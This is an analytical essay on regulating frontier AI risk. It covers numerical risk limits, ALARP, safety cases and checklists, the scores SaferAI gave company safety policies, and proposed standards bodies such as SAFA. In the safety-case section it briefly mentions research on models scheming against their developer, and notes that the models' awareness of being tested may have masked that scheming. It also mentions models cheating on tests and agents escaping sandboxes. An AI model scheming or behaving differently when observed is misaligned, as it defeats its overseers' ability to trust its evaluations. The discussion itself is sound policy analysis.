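A regulator could set a numerical limit that combines the probability of a harm with its severity. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the safety policies of twelve companies and found that none set such a limit.

A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 people amounts to 0.1 expected deaths a year. If this estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.01 to 1. With a limit of 0.2, the central estimate passes, but the top of the range is five times the limit. If the true figure is spread evenly over the range on a logarithmic scale, so that it is as likely to be below 0.1 as above it, its average is about 0.21, which also exceeds the limit. The rule therefore has to state whether the central estimate, the average or a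 cautious upper estimate must be below the limit.

Very different dangers can also have the same number of expected deaths. A 1 in 10 chance of one death and a 1 in 10 million chance of a million deaths both come to 0.1. The larger disaster could overwhelm hospitals and bring down governments, so it seems reasonable to accept the first risk and refuse the second. The figure also leaves out injuries, economic damage, a lasting loss of control over AI, who would die, whether they had agreed to the risk, and how many lives the model might save. And it covers only one model. If 20 models each carry an independent 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in ten years is about 2%.

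British safety law instead requires developers of dangerous systems to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Feakins and colleagues explain that the person responsible can stop adding protections when the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. This avoids a problem with measuring risk as probability times severity, which can make even a negligible chance of human extinction seem infinitely bad and so rule out every model.

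The cost comparison still depends on the risk estimate. If an extra safeguard costs $2 million a year and halves the 0.1 expected deaths, it costs $40 million for each death avoided. With the same factor-of-ten uncertainty, that figure could be as low as $4 million, which most regulators would consider worth paying, or as high as $400 million, which few would.

ALARP alone can also allow a very dangerous model if no affordable safeguard would help. Britain's Health and Safety Executive therefore combines it with a limit on risk. It generally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public, whatever it would cost to reduce.

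A regulator can also consider only the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with available tools. If a free model already gives the same help as Heron, blocking Heron might save nobody. But ten releases that each add 10% to the existing risk would make it 2.6 times as high, and a regulator could miss that increase unless it compared every release with the same starting date, like the 2021 baseline in OpenAI's framework.

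The companies' wording can weaken the test further. According to Stelling and colleagues, Meta committed to stop development only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If two companies had equally dangerous models, neither would uniquely enable a catastrophe, and both companies could continue development under that wording.

Finally, a regulator can rely on expert judgement. Experts can consider evidence that doesn't fit a formula, such as a worrying passage in a model's reasoning. But a verdict of "acceptable" reveals little about how they reached it. Suppose five experts put the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 in a million, 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The middle estimate is 1 in 10,000, but the average is about 1 in 490 because one estimate is much higher than the others. Panel members should write down their estimates separately before discussing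 them, and the panel should publish the range.

The best approach is probably to set a numerical ceiling on risk, require risks below it to be kept as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and require experts to give numerical estimates. Added risk is useful for deciding whether a particular restriction would achieve anything, but it shouldn't be the only standard.

### Checklists and safety cases

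A developer also needs a way to show that it has met the standard. With a checklist, every developer answers the same questions, such as whether outside testers had a version of the model without safeguards, or how quickly staff can shut the model down. An auditor can check the answers fairly quickly and compare companies. But a checklist covers only the dangers its writers thought of, and the company behind Heron could have met every item on one.

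A safety case, a method the British nuclear industry formally adopted in 1965, can deal with new dangers better because the developer has to base the argument on the particular model and how it will be used. But a reviewer needs more skill to judge it. Used badly, it becomes what engineers call "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision without real scrutiny.

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think that AI safety cases have borrowed the name from older industries without much of the method. In established safety engineering, developers begin by listing the hazards (possible sources of harm). They remove each hazard if they can, and otherwise make the harm less likely or less severe. They track this work in a hazard log. A named risk owner then decides whether to accept the residual risk or spend more on reducing it. This process continues from the start of development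 until the system goes out of use.

For Heron, the company might remove some data on viruses before training, then add filters and limit the riskiest features to vetted biologists. The hazard log would list these steps and the tests of each. An executive would then have to sign a statement accepting that about 12 would-be attackers a year would still get help, and might well ask for better safeguards before signing.

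Aircraft engineers test what happens when a bird hits a propeller, but for safety they rely mainly on design decisions they made years earlier. AI safety cases usually start much later, and many argue that a finished model is safe because testers found nothing wrong with it.

Feakins and colleagues also find gaps in the arguments. One published template lists evidence that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack but doesn't explain why that evidence is enough. Some AI safety cases count only catastrophes as harms, so a model that pursues a badly specified goal would count as a hazard only once it could kill thousands of people. A safety engineer would want to record the problem much earlier.

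Another problem is that AI developers have no agreed requirements to meet. Car makers can take theirs from ISO 26262, an international standard that sets stricter demands for parts whose failure would be more dangerous. Without an equivalent, AI developers often write both the requirements and the argument that they have met them.

The criticism about timing is convincing, and OpenAI partly addresses it in its September guidelines by asking for safety documentation before reinforcement learning. It is less clear how much else will transfer. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods will be hard to apply to systems as unpredictable as frontier models. Their example of reducing a risk is work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research cut the rate of scheming, or covertly working against the developer, from over 10% to under 1%. But the models' awareness that they were being tested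 may account for part of that fall.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has a more basic objection. He thinks safety cases have bad effects on how people reason, and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development. Both could be right, since a team that has to argue for a release will be tempted to look for evidence that supports it. The dissent report that OpenAI's guidelines require should help, and so would logging failures that did no damage. thezvi wants OpenAI to count a misalignment incident as soon as a model attempts something harmful, even if a safeguard blocks it.

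A reviewer should allow for the chance that even a careful safety case is wrong. Suppose a case puts the yearly risk at 1 in 10,000, but there is a 5% chance that its argument has a serious flaw and the real risk is 1 in 100. The overall risk is then about 1 in 1,700, or six times the stated figure. Making the stated figure ten times smaller would barely lower the overall risk, because most of it comes from the possible flaw, so the developer would do better to pay someone to look for that flaw.

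Checklists and safety cases work well together. A checklist is enough for settled practices, such as keeping complete records, and leaves the reviewer more time for the new parts of the safety case.

### How the company policies scored

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the twelve policies against 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each policy received between 0% and 100% on each criterion, with firm commitments scoring higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher initially scored most of the criteria, and a second scored the governance criteria. Two others then checked all the scores for consistency.

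Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The table's last column shows what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

| Area | Highest score | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | OpenAI, 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | OpenAI, 28% | 17% | 39% |
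| Reducing risks | Anthropic, 41% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | Anthropic, 49% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | Anthropic, 34% | 18% | 54% |

The typical company could therefore triple its score by adopting practices that other companies already use. Some of the best practices came from companies with low overall scores. Amazon scored 18% overall but 74% for its security measures, and Naver scored 10% overall but 90% for specifying how often it would run tests.

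Copying one another's policies would not fix the weaknesses that all the companies share. No policy set a clear numerical standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. None had a real process for finding kinds of risk not already listed. No company promised in its policy not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, though Anthropic and OpenAI have since accepted some limits on their control over what evaluators publish.

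These scores measure what companies promise in writing. A company that broke detailed promises would score higher than one with good habits and a short policy. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share its evaluation results. The choice of documents also affects the ranking. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch, which assesses a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI had also helped write the policy of G42, which came third.

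The results are partly out of date, because they cover version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy rather than version 3.0. They are still good evidence that the policies are too vague for an outsider to enforce. SB 53 may make this worse, since a company that makes precise promises is easier to fine than one that promises to act "as appropriate". A law that enforces company policies should therefore also specify the minimum they must contain.

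### Who is writing the standards

California has to decide how precise those policies must be. In a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Ziosi and her co-authors list this as one of the main choices in applying SB 53, along with which companies to cover and how to sort incident reports by urgency. They write that regulating early may lock in ineffective policies, but waiting leaves people exposed to serious harm. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better laws, and think California still needs more capable evaluators, fuller incident reports and a response to AI that automates its own development.

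That reading seems sensible for a law with such modest penalties. Some people who worked on the report have since joined organisations it concerns: one writer went to Anthropic, another to the California office that receives companies' incident reports, and an adviser to OpenAI. These moves show how few experts have no connection to the companies or the regulator, though they don't make the findings wrong.

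On 18 November, Governor Newsom released an expert panel's recommendations, which go much further. The panel wants the state, rather than the companies, to set baseline standards, and wants independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that the state standards would refer to national and international ones, and that officials could order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. These are proposals, and the legislature does not return until 7 December.

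Australia also plans to put its standards into law. On 10 November its government announced protections that frontier AI companies will have to adopt. A new regulator would enforce them, and the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide technical advice. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement included no draft law, starting date or threshold for deciding which companies it would cover.

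Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body of their own. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The other details are less certain because they come mostly from The Information's unnamed sources. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies hope to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. The body's provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA.

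SAFA would support outside testing before release, write guidelines for reporting incidents, work out what the companies' voluntary commitments mean in practice and set qualifications for auditors, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. The planners disagree about whether SAFA should also test models itself. Some think the US government's testing centre has too few resources to do the testing alone.

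The companies originally wanted a body under federal oversight. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed one that would receive models 30 days before release. Its tests would be voluntary at first, but once they had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the United States, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an order, but the plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to reach agreement within the industry first.

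### Who should set the pass mark

There is a good case for letting companies write much of the technical material, because their staff know how models cheat on tests, how agents escape from sandboxes and which safeguards slow a product down too much to be practical. Judging by the scores that Stelling and colleagues report, a body could bring a large improvement just by making its members adopt each other's best practices.

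The companies are modeling SAFA on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. FINRA is a private body that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them and can fine or expel them. Most brokers who deal with the public have to join, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA and approves its rules. Without those two features, a company that disliked a SAFA standard could presumably leave, or persuade the other members to lower it. Agreements between competitors can also raise antitrust problems, though thezvi notes that these would not arise if a law required the same conduct.

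The founders could also write rules that favor them over their rivals. SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment, and 李 reports that some in the industry fear it will shut out competitors, especially developers of open models. Similarly, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the law Amodei wants "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb the fixed costs more easily than small ones, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* presents as a way around this objection. The exemption would help most startups, but it should end if a small company's model turns out to be dangerous.

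The strongest reason to limit the industry's role is that technical expertise can't settle how much risk other people should bear. An engineer at the company behind Heron may know better than anyone how often the filters fail. But most of the people an attack would kill are neither employees nor shareholders, and they have no say in whether the policy should require 95% or 99.975%. As reported, SAFA's tasks cover testing, reporting and compliance, but not setting a limit on residual risk. The White House Accord doesn't provide for such a limit either, because its auditors check only whether a company's controls work.

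An industry body could reasonably write the test methods, with independent auditors checking that companies follow them and a legislature or public agency setting the limit on risk. The agency would need enough experts of its own to notice if the industry's tests had become too easy. It should also set one limit on the combined risk from all frontier models, and lower each model's share as more come into use.
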